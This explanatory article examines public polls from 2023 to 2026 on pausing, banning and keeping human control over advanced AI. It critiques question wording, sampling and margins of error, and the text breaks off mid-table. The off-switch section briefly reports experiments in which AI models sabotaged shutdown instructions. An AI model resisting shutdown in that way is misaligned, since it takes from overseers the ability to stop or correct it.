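# Public polling on human oversight, shutdown and pausing advanced AI

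## What these polls ask and how to read them

Polls on the control of artificial intelligence (AI) measure how much control the public wants humans to keep over AI systems and how fast it thinks companies should build more powerful ones. Pollsters were already asking these questions in the United States, Britain and other countries in 2021, and the subject has since become a political issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October 2026 that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump had pushed back, citing competition with China.

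Polls about different uses of AI can seem to conflict when their results are compared. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a US organisation that researches and polls on AI policy, found that 86% of likely US voters in June 2026 agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), a survey by IE University in Spain, found that 51% of Europeans favoured cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. The first result seems to favour human control and the second seems to favour giving some of it up, but the surveys covered different proposals, in different places, five years apart. A person could agree with both proposals without contradiction.

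### The things polls ask about

The broadest questions concern human control as a general aim. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults told the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, that the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. That answer doesn't specify how to keep control. One way is human oversight, in which people can check, correct or overrule an AI system, either in individual decisions or by supervising the companies that build it. Another is an off switch, a reliable way for people to shut a system down, though pollsters rarely say who would hold it or how it would work. Someone might want a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis but oppose an off switch for hospital systems because a sudden shutdown could harm patients.

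A slowdown means that AI development continues at a lower speed. A person can want an off switch without wanting a slowdown, since a company could fit a switch to every new model and still release models as fast as before.

A pause goes further than a slowdown by temporarily halting some AI development, for a fixed time or until developers meet a stated condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked US adults about both in one survey. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe. Some respondents must therefore have supported the slower pace but not the pause.

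A ban prohibits building some class of AI system. People who want a halt until researchers can show that a system is safe expect the work to resume one day, and they may well oppose a lasting ban. Pollsters do not always distinguish the two. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which give the wording and results of the June survey, the option labelled "Ban" is effectively a pause, because it would outlaw more powerful systems only "for the time being", until research proves them safe. Other pollsters make a clearer distinction. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. Some questions limit the pause or ban to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, and each pollster words that definition differently.

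Whether AI should hold political authority is a separate question from how fast companies should develop it. A voter who would ban anything more powerful than today's systems might still trust a current one with a seat in parliament. Another might find that idea absurd but not object to the pace of development.

### Who answers

One of the two main ways pollsters find respondents is through a probability panel, a pool of people recruited by random selection from the population. NORC builds its panel, AmeriSpeak, by randomly selecting households from a list that covers about 97% of those in the US, then contacting them by mail, email, telephone or in person, according to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). Because each household on the list has a known chance of selection, statisticians can draw conclusions about the population from the sample.

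Many of the people selected never take part. For a poll in July 2026, NORC reported a recruitment rate of 24.9% for the panel and a completion rate of 29.7% for the survey. Multiplied together, these give a response rate of 7.4%.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. The AI Policy Institute drew its June 2026 sample from such panels through a supplier called Cint Exchange. IE University used panels that recruit through social media, direct mail and referrals from other members, and YouGov (2026), a large polling company, uses its own opt-in panel. Nobody knows the chance that a given person ends up in one of these pools, so the pollster relies heavily on weighting, which counts some respondents more and others less until the sample resembles the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. (Pollsters weight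 probability samples too, but those need less correction.) Weighting can adjust only for traits that the pollster has measured. People who fill in online surveys for rewards may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which could bias a poll about AI.

### How the pollster puts the question

The off-switch result comes from an agree/disagree item, in which respondents say whether they agree with a single statement. They aren't shown any drawbacks or alternatives, so a high figure shows that people like an idea but is weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

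Support/oppose questions concern a particular policy, and pollsters often add a short argument for each side. When the AI Policy Institute asked about government testing of AI models for national security risks, it told respondents that testing could catch serious risks early, but could also slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over private companies. Of those respondents, 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it.

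In a forced choice, respondents pick between two or more stated positions, so the result depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When the institute set its temporary ban against no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban. When it set the same ban against mandatory safety measures for advanced models, 21% chose the ban. Many people apparently preferred a ban to no regulation but preferred safety measures to a ban, so neither figure alone shows the level of support for one.

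Other questions offer a scale of answers, so readers need to check which answers the pollster added together. AP-NORC's eight in ten combines people who called human control "extremely" important with those who called it "very" important, and IE University's 51% combines "strongly" and "somewhat" in favour. IE's published results also show no "don't know" responses, although few Europeans had probably thought much about algorithms in parliament before the survey.

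Two US polls on the speed of AI development show how a "not sure" option can affect results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's September figures were 64% too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The "too fast" share barely changed, but the other two grew considerably, perhaps because unsure people had to pick an answer, though seven months of news may also have changed some views.

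### Sponsors and published wording

A poll's sponsor usually decides what to ask, which alternatives to offer and which number to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute designed its own June questionnaire. Its release for an earlier survey, *New Polling* (2026), quoted Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network as saying that the results were "why we need AI legislation now". A sponsor's stake in the results does not make them wrong, but it is a good reason to read the question before the headline.

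The institute makes that possible by publishing toplines, which give the exact wording of each question and the result for the whole sample. It also reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and that the results were close. This is some reassurance about the panel, although YouGov's panel is also opt-in, but it doesn't test whether the questions were worded well.

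Headlines can differ greatly from the wording of the poll question. IE University announced its 2021 finding under the title *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. The question described a parliament with fewer human members, in which an AI algorithm with access to the respondent's data would hold the vacated seats and work to "maximise your interests". It did not mention robots, and a reader who saw only the headline would think it proposed abolishing human politicians.

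### The margin of error

Most polls come with a margin of error, the range within which a result would usually fall if only sampling chance were at work. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who give a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within the margin of the true figure. Pollsters normally report the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest.

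The AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,007 people and reports a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error at p = 0.5 would be 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or ±3.09 points. The gap is probably due to the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. Because the margin grows with the square root of the variance, the implied design effect is (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample size of about 545, meaning that on this measure the poll is as precise as a simple random sample of that many people.

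AP-NORC's September poll had 2,140 respondents, which would give a margin of error of ±2.1 points for a simple random sample. The center reports ±2.9, which implies a design effect of about 1.87 and an effective sample of roughly 1,140.

Few pollsters print the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a design effect of 1.67 for an AI poll of 1,320 adults, and its margin of ±3.48 points matches the formula to within rounding. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2025) printed a margin of ±1.99 points for 2,413 voters from opt-in panels, almost exactly what the formula gives without a design effect. With a design effect like the AI Policy Institute's, its margin would have been about ±2.7 points. A smaller printed margin can therefore result from a different calculation rather than greater precision.

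Margins of error are narrower for lopsided results and wider for subgroups. The AI Policy Institute's margin of ±4.2 points shrinks to about ±2.9 for a result of 86%. In AP-NORC's July poll, the margin was ±3.7 points for the whole sample, ±6.0 for Republicans and ±8.2 for independents, so a gap of a few points between parties may be due to chance.

### What the margin leaves out

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, which opt-in panels lack. Those polls print a margin by convention, and the true uncertainty could be larger by an amount that nobody can calculate from the sample alone. Non-response is a related problem for probability panels. If the 7% or so who take part think differently about AI from non-participants of the same age, education and vote, weighting will not correct for the difference.

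The margin of error also excludes the effects of question wording and order, as Fox News notes in the method statement for one of its AI polls. For instance, the AI Policy Institute's off-switch item came directly after two statements about losing control of AI, which may have made some respondents more likely to agree. The published results don't include a version with the off-switch item first, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

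Some respondents answer carelessly or dishonestly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 people from opt-in panels for Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 7% answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions. In a similar Pew study from 2023, the figure was 8% in opt-in samples and between 1% and 2% in probability panels. Inattentive respondents also tend to pick answers near the top of a list. Pollsters try to catch such people with attention checks, and the AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed them. Mercer warns, however, that many checks miss most bogus respondents and that honest respondents can fail them.

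Respondents who say yes to everything distort small percentages more than large ones. Suppose they make up 7% of a sample. If the poll shows 86% in favour of a proposal, support among the other respondents is about 85%, so the careless answers changed almost nothing. But if only 5% of the other respondents hold some unusual view, the poll will show about 12%, more than double the real share. The distortion also varies by age. In a 2022 Pew Research Center experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Opt-in results therefore need more caution when they show that a small minority, or an unusually high share of young people, supports handing power to AI than when they show a large majority for an off switch.

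## Surveys on a pause, 2023 to 2025

Most of the early polling on a pause was a response to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023).

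### Polls on the letter

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter out of fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly), 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure. The question did not specify which kinds of development would stop, and few respondents could have known that the letter concerned only the training of new models above a certain level.

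YouGov had mentioned only the people who wanted a pause and their reasons, which may have encouraged respondents to agree. It tested this a few days later, between 7 and 11 April, by randomly giving 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question mentioned no arguments, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when YouGov added critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits. Opposition was between 19% and 22%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among these versions. That is reasonable, but only about 330 people saw each version, so chance could hide or produce a difference of around 7 points between any two.

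With the original wording, support was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, about a week later. That drop is slightly too large to attribute to chance. The second poll covered citizens instead of all adults, and its question about human extinction came before the one about the pause. That order would probably raise support if it had any effect. Perhaps the letter had less influence once it was no longer fresh news.

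Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, ran its own version on 14 April. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% answered "don't know". To put less pressure on respondents to agree, they said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number. They also briefly stated the opposing view, attributing it to "other technology leaders".

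The sample came from Prolific, an opt-in platform where people take part in paid studies. Of 2,523 respondents, 2,444 completed the survey and passed two attention checks. The invitation described it only as a survey about current attitudes, so people with a special interest in AI had no particular reason to sign up. Elsey and Moss used a statistical model to estimate how people with each combination of traits, such as age, education, state and party, would answer, and averaged these estimates according to each group's share of the population. Like ordinary weighting, this corrects only for the traits in the model.

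Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral description may explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. Another likely reason is that they offered a neutral answer, which YouGov did not. Among respondents who took a side, support was 67% in their poll and 75% in YouGov's version with arguments for and against, so the neutral option seems to explain only part of the gap.

In the same survey, 72% of adults said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI, and more people expected AI to do good than harm. Many of those who backed a pause were probably not very anxious about the technology. Elsey and Moss warn that the topic was new to most respondents and that such questions can produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports in *US public opinion on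 AI, September 2023* (2023) that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the country's most important political issue.

### Slowing down, pausing and banning in 2023

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched that summer with a poll of 1,001 voters, which YouGov conducted online from 18 to 21 July. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. The institute said it would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and "pressure" them to act.

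Those two numbers may come from different questions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the group updated until January 2024, reports that 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and deployment and 12% preferred to speed it up. On a second question, which included brief arguments, 82% preferred to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% preferred to speed up.

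Support was lower for a stronger proposal in the same poll. AI Impacts records that 62% agreed it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. These answers came from one sample in one week, so comparing them is more informative than comparing separate polls. About a quarter of voters took no side on the legal pause, and some of them may have liked the idea of a pause but not government enforcement.

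In the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 49% of US adults said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Yet 69% supported a six-month pause, so at least a fifth of respondents supported a pause without saying that AI development was too fast. They may have seen six months as a precaution with little downside, or agreed with a proposal that sounded sensible.

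Another AIMS result points to the second explanation. In the survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% said they opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. The two shares add up to 108%, so some people apparently agree with whichever version they get. Supporters still far outnumber opponents, but the overlap suggests that the 71% is too high.

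Americans in 2023 seem to have liked a short pause on unspecified work much more than a ban on AI research. In March 2023, before the letter had drawn much attention, the polling company Public First asked 2,052 US adults about "banning new research into AI". According to AI Impacts, 24% thought this was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey

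In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2023 letter, commissioned its own survey. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. The institute was about to start another campaign, and that October it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

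Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defined two kinds of future system rather than referring to an existing model such as GPT-4. It described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a scientific project from start to finish or diagnosing patients as well as a specialist. Superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing even better AI systems. Respondents also read that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

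The introduction was fairly balanced for a campaigning sponsor. Respondents read that supporters expected great benefits and critics warned of serious risks, and they rated lists of both. They rated some benefits of expert-level AI more highly than any of its risks. For example, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, while 64% said the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to. For superhuman AI, the highest-rated benefit and the highest-rated risk scored about the same. But the risks listed for superhuman AI included human extinction, and if the questionnaire followed the order of the report, respondents considered it just before the questions about a pause.

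The survey asked about policy in two ways. In the first, respondents rated several approaches separately. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, with 12% against, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. Some may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, while others may have approved of anything that sounded careful.

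In the second, respondents had to choose one position on each kind of AI. For expert-level AI, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it and 40% said that development should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64% gave one of these two answers, including 30% who chose "never". This 64% comes from a different question than the 64% for an immediate pause. Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible.

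The institute describes that 5% as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development. That description is questionable, because respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to what companies were doing. Bryson Gillette counts 17% in favour of either option for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI, which are still small minorities. Its summary gives the expert-level figure as just under one in ten, which does not match its detailed results.

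The two formats gave different results among people who knew little about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current systems can do, and about 15% scored in the lowest group. In that group, 39% supported unrestricted development when they rated it on its own, but only 21% chose normal or maximum speed for expert-level AI when they had to pick one position. An immediate pause was still the group's second most popular approach. Some people probably approved of both unrestricted development and a pause, which makes the group's stated support for a pause hard to rely on.

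Respondents most often said that international scientific organisations should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national regulatory agencies a close second. Independent scientific organisations came third and the companies developing the technology fourth, although the group with the lowest knowledge scores ranked the companies first.

Respondents did not expect the caution they wanted. About half thought companies would develop expert-level AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, and this was also the most common expectation for superhuman AI. Three-quarters expected someone to develop expert-level AI, and 15% thought something would prevent it.

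The sampling is harder to judge than the questions. Bryson Gillette says it selected all respondents randomly, contacted them by text message or through a panel, and interviewed them online, but it does not say how the panel recruited its members. Its margin of error of ±2.2 points matches the formula for a simple random sample of 2,000, which does not account for weighting.

### When a pause would end

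Verasight, a US survey company, interviewed 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 and paid for the survey itself. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", while 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Just over half of the supporters were strongly in favour.

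The company recruited its panel partly through randomly chosen addresses and phone numbers and partly through targeted online advertising, so the sample falls between a probability panel and an opt-in one. Its margin of ±3.1 points seems to allow for weighting, since the basic formula would give ±2.5. The question has a similar weakness to YouGov's first one. Respondents were told that "some experts" had proposed the pause, but not that others opposed it.

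The 2023 polls mostly asked about a fixed-term pause. After six months, companies could resume work without anyone's permission, and opponents of AI would have to win a new argument to extend the pause. Respondents could estimate what would be lost, although the letter's wording, "at least" six months, allowed a longer pause.

The pause in Verasight's survey would end when politicians act. Respondents can imagine that event, since they would know if Congress passed a law, but they may disagree on how strict the law has to be. For example, a requirement to publish test results might satisfy some respondents but not those who want a licensing agency. If Congress did nothing, the pause could last for years, although the word "temporary" may have led respondents to expect a short one.

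The condition in the Future of Life Institute's question, that advanced AI must first be proven safe, is much harder to meet. It has no end date and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue the work. Respondents may also have different ideas of proof. Some would be satisfied if a model passed a set of tests, as a new drug does. Others would want near certainty that no future system could escape human control, and if they think such certainty is impossible, the pause amounts to a ban.

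Respondents also disagreed about whether international scientists or the companies should judge a system, and the two could reach very different verdicts. If the companies decided, the pause might end quickly. The 64% therefore includes people who would accept quite different policies, and some of them might be unhappy with the one adopted.

An open-ended condition could make a pause more or less popular. An indefinite halt is a bigger sacrifice than a six-month one, which should put some people off. But "until proven safe" is hard to reject, because opposing it can sound like supporting unsafe technology. The simplest way to find out would be to randomly ask some respondents about a fixed-term pause and others about a conditional one, but none of these pollsters did.

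The downsides of a pause matter more the longer it could last, but these questions barely covered them. YouGov cited critics who mentioned lost benefits, but none of these pollsters asked what should happen if other countries carried on. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2024 Public First poll in which respondents had to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. More chose staying at the frontier (43%) than responsible development (35%).

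A Fox News poll in December 2025 seems to show the opposite. Eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But Fox News presented careful development as a way to manage risks, whereas Public First said that the US might lose its lead as a result. Neither question mentioned a pause, but the answers suggest that support for one could fall considerably if the question said that China might get ahead.

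### Whether support grew

Roussel and colleagues argue, partly from opinion polls, that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their paper, two of whose authors work at the Future of Life Institute, reports that about 60% in 2023 supported the six-month pause and that 64% in 2025 wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. A four-point gap between samples of these sizes could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the polls asked different questions, and the 64% includes people who want nobody to build superintelligence at all.

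The main results on a pause show how much depends on which polls one compares.

| Survey | Date | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | Six-month pause on some AI development, with supporters' arguments | 69% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | The same pause, with no arguments | 57% |
| Elsey and Moss | 14 April 2023 | Pause on certain AI research, with both sides' views | 51% |
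| AIPI | 18–21 July 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% |
| Sentience Institute (AIMS) | 2023 | Six-month pause on AI development | 69% |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | Pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% |

Support was five points lower in the Future of Life Institute's survey than in YouGov's first poll, but 16 points higher in Verasight's survey than in Elsey and Moss's. Both gaps combine any real change in opinion with differences in the proposal, the answer options and the sample. Support in the 2023 polls alone ranged from 49% to 69%, so two 2025 results within that range aren't enough to establish a trend in either direction.

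YouGov asked about the six-month pause again in June and August 2023. AI Impacts lists support of 56% and 58%, almost the same as the 57% in April for the version of the question without arguments. Support was therefore stable for at least a few months after the letter left the headlines, which counts somewhat against the idea that people were only reacting to the news. These polls do not measure support in 2025.

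Public First covered a longer period. In 2023, 33% of its US respondents wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to keep the current pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues again found about a third for slowing down, about a third for the current pace and a small minority for acceleration. A ban on new AI research also remained unpopular, with 22% saying it should happen now and 35% calling it a bad idea. Respondents could also say they were open to a ban later. Opinion seems to have changed little over a year in which AI products spread quickly.

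Public First (2025) found less enthusiasm than before for introducing specific AI policies immediately, and more people who considered them bad ideas. Americans of both parties were also torn over whether slowing AI development was possible. The policies covered much more than a pause, so the results don't show that support for one had fallen. But they make it harder to argue from the other polls that the public had moved steadily towards tighter limits since 2023.

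## The off-switch survey of June 2026

Most of the polls from 2023 to 2025 were about the speed of AI development. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about both speed and control, and found 86% support for an off switch. It interviewed 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June.

### Three statements about control

Respondents could agree with each statement, disagree or say they were not sure. The full off-switch statement was "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Another was that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" as they grow more powerful, and that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed." The last was that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them".

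The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break the results down by group, give these percentages:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure | Democrats agreeing | Republicans agreeing | Independents agreeing | Ages 18–34 agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 86 | 6 | 9 | 88 | 83 | 86 | 74 |
| Congress should address loss of control | 84 | 7 | 10 | 87 | 82 | 82 | 77 |
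| Nothing smarter than humans until companies can control it | 82 | 8 | 10 | 84 | 83 | 79 | 76 |

The gaps between Democrats and Republicans are small enough that they could be due to chance. Such small gaps are unusual for a sample in which 81% of Republicans approved of President Trump's performance and 94% of Democrats disapproved.

Age made more difference. Agreement with the off switch rose from 74% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 94% among those aged 65 and over, and disagreement fell from 13% to 2%. The youngest group had only 214 respondents, so its figure has a margin of error of roughly ±8 points, but the 20-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. The youngest voters were also the least concerned about AI in this survey, although results from other polls differ on this.

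Part of the age gap may come from careless answers. Mercer found that insincere respondents in opt-in panels often claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, probably falsely in many cases. Those who say yes to everything would raise agreement among young people. Those who click at random would pull it towards an even split, making young voters look more sceptical than they are. Disagreement was also unusually high among Hispanic respondents, at 18%, which is consistent with random clicking, but the sample included only 55 of them, so this is weak evidence.

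The sample represents likely voters rather than all adults. Among people who did not vote in 2024 or chose a minor candidate, 76% wanted an off switch and 12% did not. This group has little weight in the results, so a survey of all adults might have found somewhat lower support.

The statement about Congress combines two claims. Someone might think the risk is serious but distrust Congress to handle it, or doubt the risk but see no harm in a precaution. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how many voters believe there is a serious risk of losing control.

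The statement about smarter-than-human AI comes close to a conditional pause, but it doesn't mention a law or specify who would judge the companies' demonstration. *AI Principles* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's February poll of 1,004 likely voters, found less support for a stricter version. In that poll, 69% agreed that governments or others should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support. Another 24% were not sure. The word "prohibited" and the extra conditions may each have put some people off.

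### What an off switch could mean

The institute did not tell respondents who would hold the switch, what it would cost or how it would work. Its report acknowledges that the question did not specify the mechanism, and describes three layers at which people could control an AI system.

One layer is access to the specialised chips that companies need to train and run the largest models. A government could require a licence for them, or require attestation, in which a chip sends an outside party proof of what it is and what software it is running. These controls could prevent a company from building a dangerous system, but they would stop one already running only if someone could also disable its chips or withdraw permission to use them.

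Another layer is the deployed model. Its developer can cut off customers' access, remove certain capabilities or make smaller corrections before a full shutdown. This is probably the least disruptive kind of switch, but it leaves the decision with a company that may lose money by using it. It also would not work on a copy of the model that someone had stolen or downloaded.

The last layer is physical and consists of the power supply, the network connections and access to the data centre. Cutting the power does not depend on how the model behaves, but it would also stop every other service running on the same machines. Any copies of the system in other buildings or countries would keep running.

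Voters who agree on an off switch could easily disagree about these arrangements. Some might trust a federal agency with the power to shut down a private company's product, while others would see that as government overreach. The same survey gives some idea of how they might divide, since 62% said the government should set safety standards and 24% said the companies should. If a question gave a federal agency control of the switch and mentioned the objections, support might well be closer to 62% than to 86%.

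The word "guaranteed" makes the result harder to interpret. The AI Policy Institute cites experiments in which AI models sabotaged shutdown instructions, and notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. Respondents did not read this. Someone who assumed that any computer can be unplugged could have agreed without expecting any sacrifice, while someone who knew about the experiments might have meant that companies should not run systems they cannot reliably stop. If nobody can yet provide the guarantee, a literal reading would rule out the most powerful systems for now, and it is doubtful that 86% of voters intended that.

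### Adding an opposing view

The report says most policy questions were forced choices that set each option against its strongest objection. The off-switch question and the other two statements about control did not use this format.

The Future of Life Institute's February poll allows a rough comparison because it covered shutdown in both formats. In the format where a statement was presented on its own, 83% of respondents agreed that powerful AI must have mechanisms for human operators to shut it down promptly, including 69% who agreed strongly. In the forced choice, 77% preferred a passage saying that AI must stay under human control and that powerful AI should have a dependable off-switch. Another 11% preferred a passage saying that AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter, and 12% were not sure.

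Support was only six points lower when respondents read an opposing view. This is the best evidence that the large majority in June was not entirely due to the agree/disagree format. It is not conclusive, because the passage in favour of control also called for companies to be honest about what their AI can do, which few people would oppose. The opposing passage criticised mandatory oversight and "hard control rules" but did not argue specifically against an off switch.

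Forced-choice questions can be as one-sided as single statements. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, makes this criticism of a different AI survey, from Blue Rose Research. It argues that if a question sounds like a choice between helping workers and enriching corporations, most people will choose the workers, and the pollster learns nothing about the AI policies they want. The February poll's choice between human control and machine independence is open to a similar objection.

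### How the alternative changes support for a ban

The June survey described three approaches to regulation and offered them in pairs. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the companies that make AI models would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models. The "ban" would temporarily prohibit systems more powerful than today's.

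Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute asked similar questions about data centres in the respondent's own community. The table gives the percentage who chose the ban in each case.

| Proposed ban | Alternative | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
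|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63 | 73 | 56 | 60 |
| AI more powerful than today's | Guardrails | 21 | 26 | 18 | 19 |
| New local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57 | 63 | 49 | 59 |
| New local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38 | 44 | 29 | 41 |

The crosstabs list at least 1,005 respondents for every AI question, so almost everyone answered both questions about the AI ban. At least 42% of the sample must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. The report mentions split-sample experiments, in which a pollster randomly assigns people to different versions of a question, but differences between two groups cannot explain the change in support for the ban.

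Asking everyone also has a disadvantage. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had just read about guardrails when the institute asked them to choose between a ban and no regulation. Some who wanted guardrails may have picked the ban as the closest remaining option. More respondents were also unsure about that pair (19%) than about either pair that included guardrails.

The descriptions probably also raised support for guardrails. Pew Research Center warns that the way a pollster describes each option can influence answers. The institute said the guardrails would have to prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control. It did not mention that they might fail or slow companies down. Anyone who took the description at face value had little reason to prefer a ban, since the guardrails seemed to deal with the worst dangers while development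 continued.

This also helps to explain why at least 61% of respondents agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, yet did not choose the ban over guardrails. They may have expected the guardrails to provide that control. They may also have been happy for companies to improve on today's systems as long as the new ones stayed below human level. The 82% who agreed with the statement therefore did not all favour an immediate ban.

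The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which is reasonable given how many people stopped choosing the ban when they had another option. But many more than 21% might support a ban if Congress could not agree on safety rules, or if voters came to think the rules did not work.

Education mattered more than party in the choice between the ban and guardrails: 25% of voters without a college degree chose the ban, compared with 13% of those with one. Age made little difference. Between 19% and 24% of every age group chose the ban, even though young voters were less supportive of an off switch.

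Support for banning local data centres fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails, compared with 42 points for the AI ban. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that rules for AI systems do little about a data centre's effects on its neighbours, such as its use of land and electricity, so respondents who objected to the building had no reason to change their answer. The guardrails in this version also included job protections such as worker retraining, which may have won over people with no interest in AI safety.

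The AI Policy Institute's release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, describes "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails. Respondents preferred such a data centre to a ban by 47% to 38%, short of a majority, and Democrats split evenly at 44% each. When the alternative was a data centre without AI-specific rules, 73% chose the one with guardrails. But both of those options allowed a data centre, so people who wanted none could only choose the version they disliked less or say they were not sure.

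### Eight questions on federal oversight

The report also compares eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, in which support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute presents this as evidence that a majority supports oversight even when the wording changes. The table gives the percentages on each side, and the last column shows whether the question included an argument against oversight.

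| Proposal | For oversight | Against | Ages 18–34 for | Argument against included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails instead of no regulation | 78 | 8 | 75 | No |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71 | 13 | 46 | Yes |
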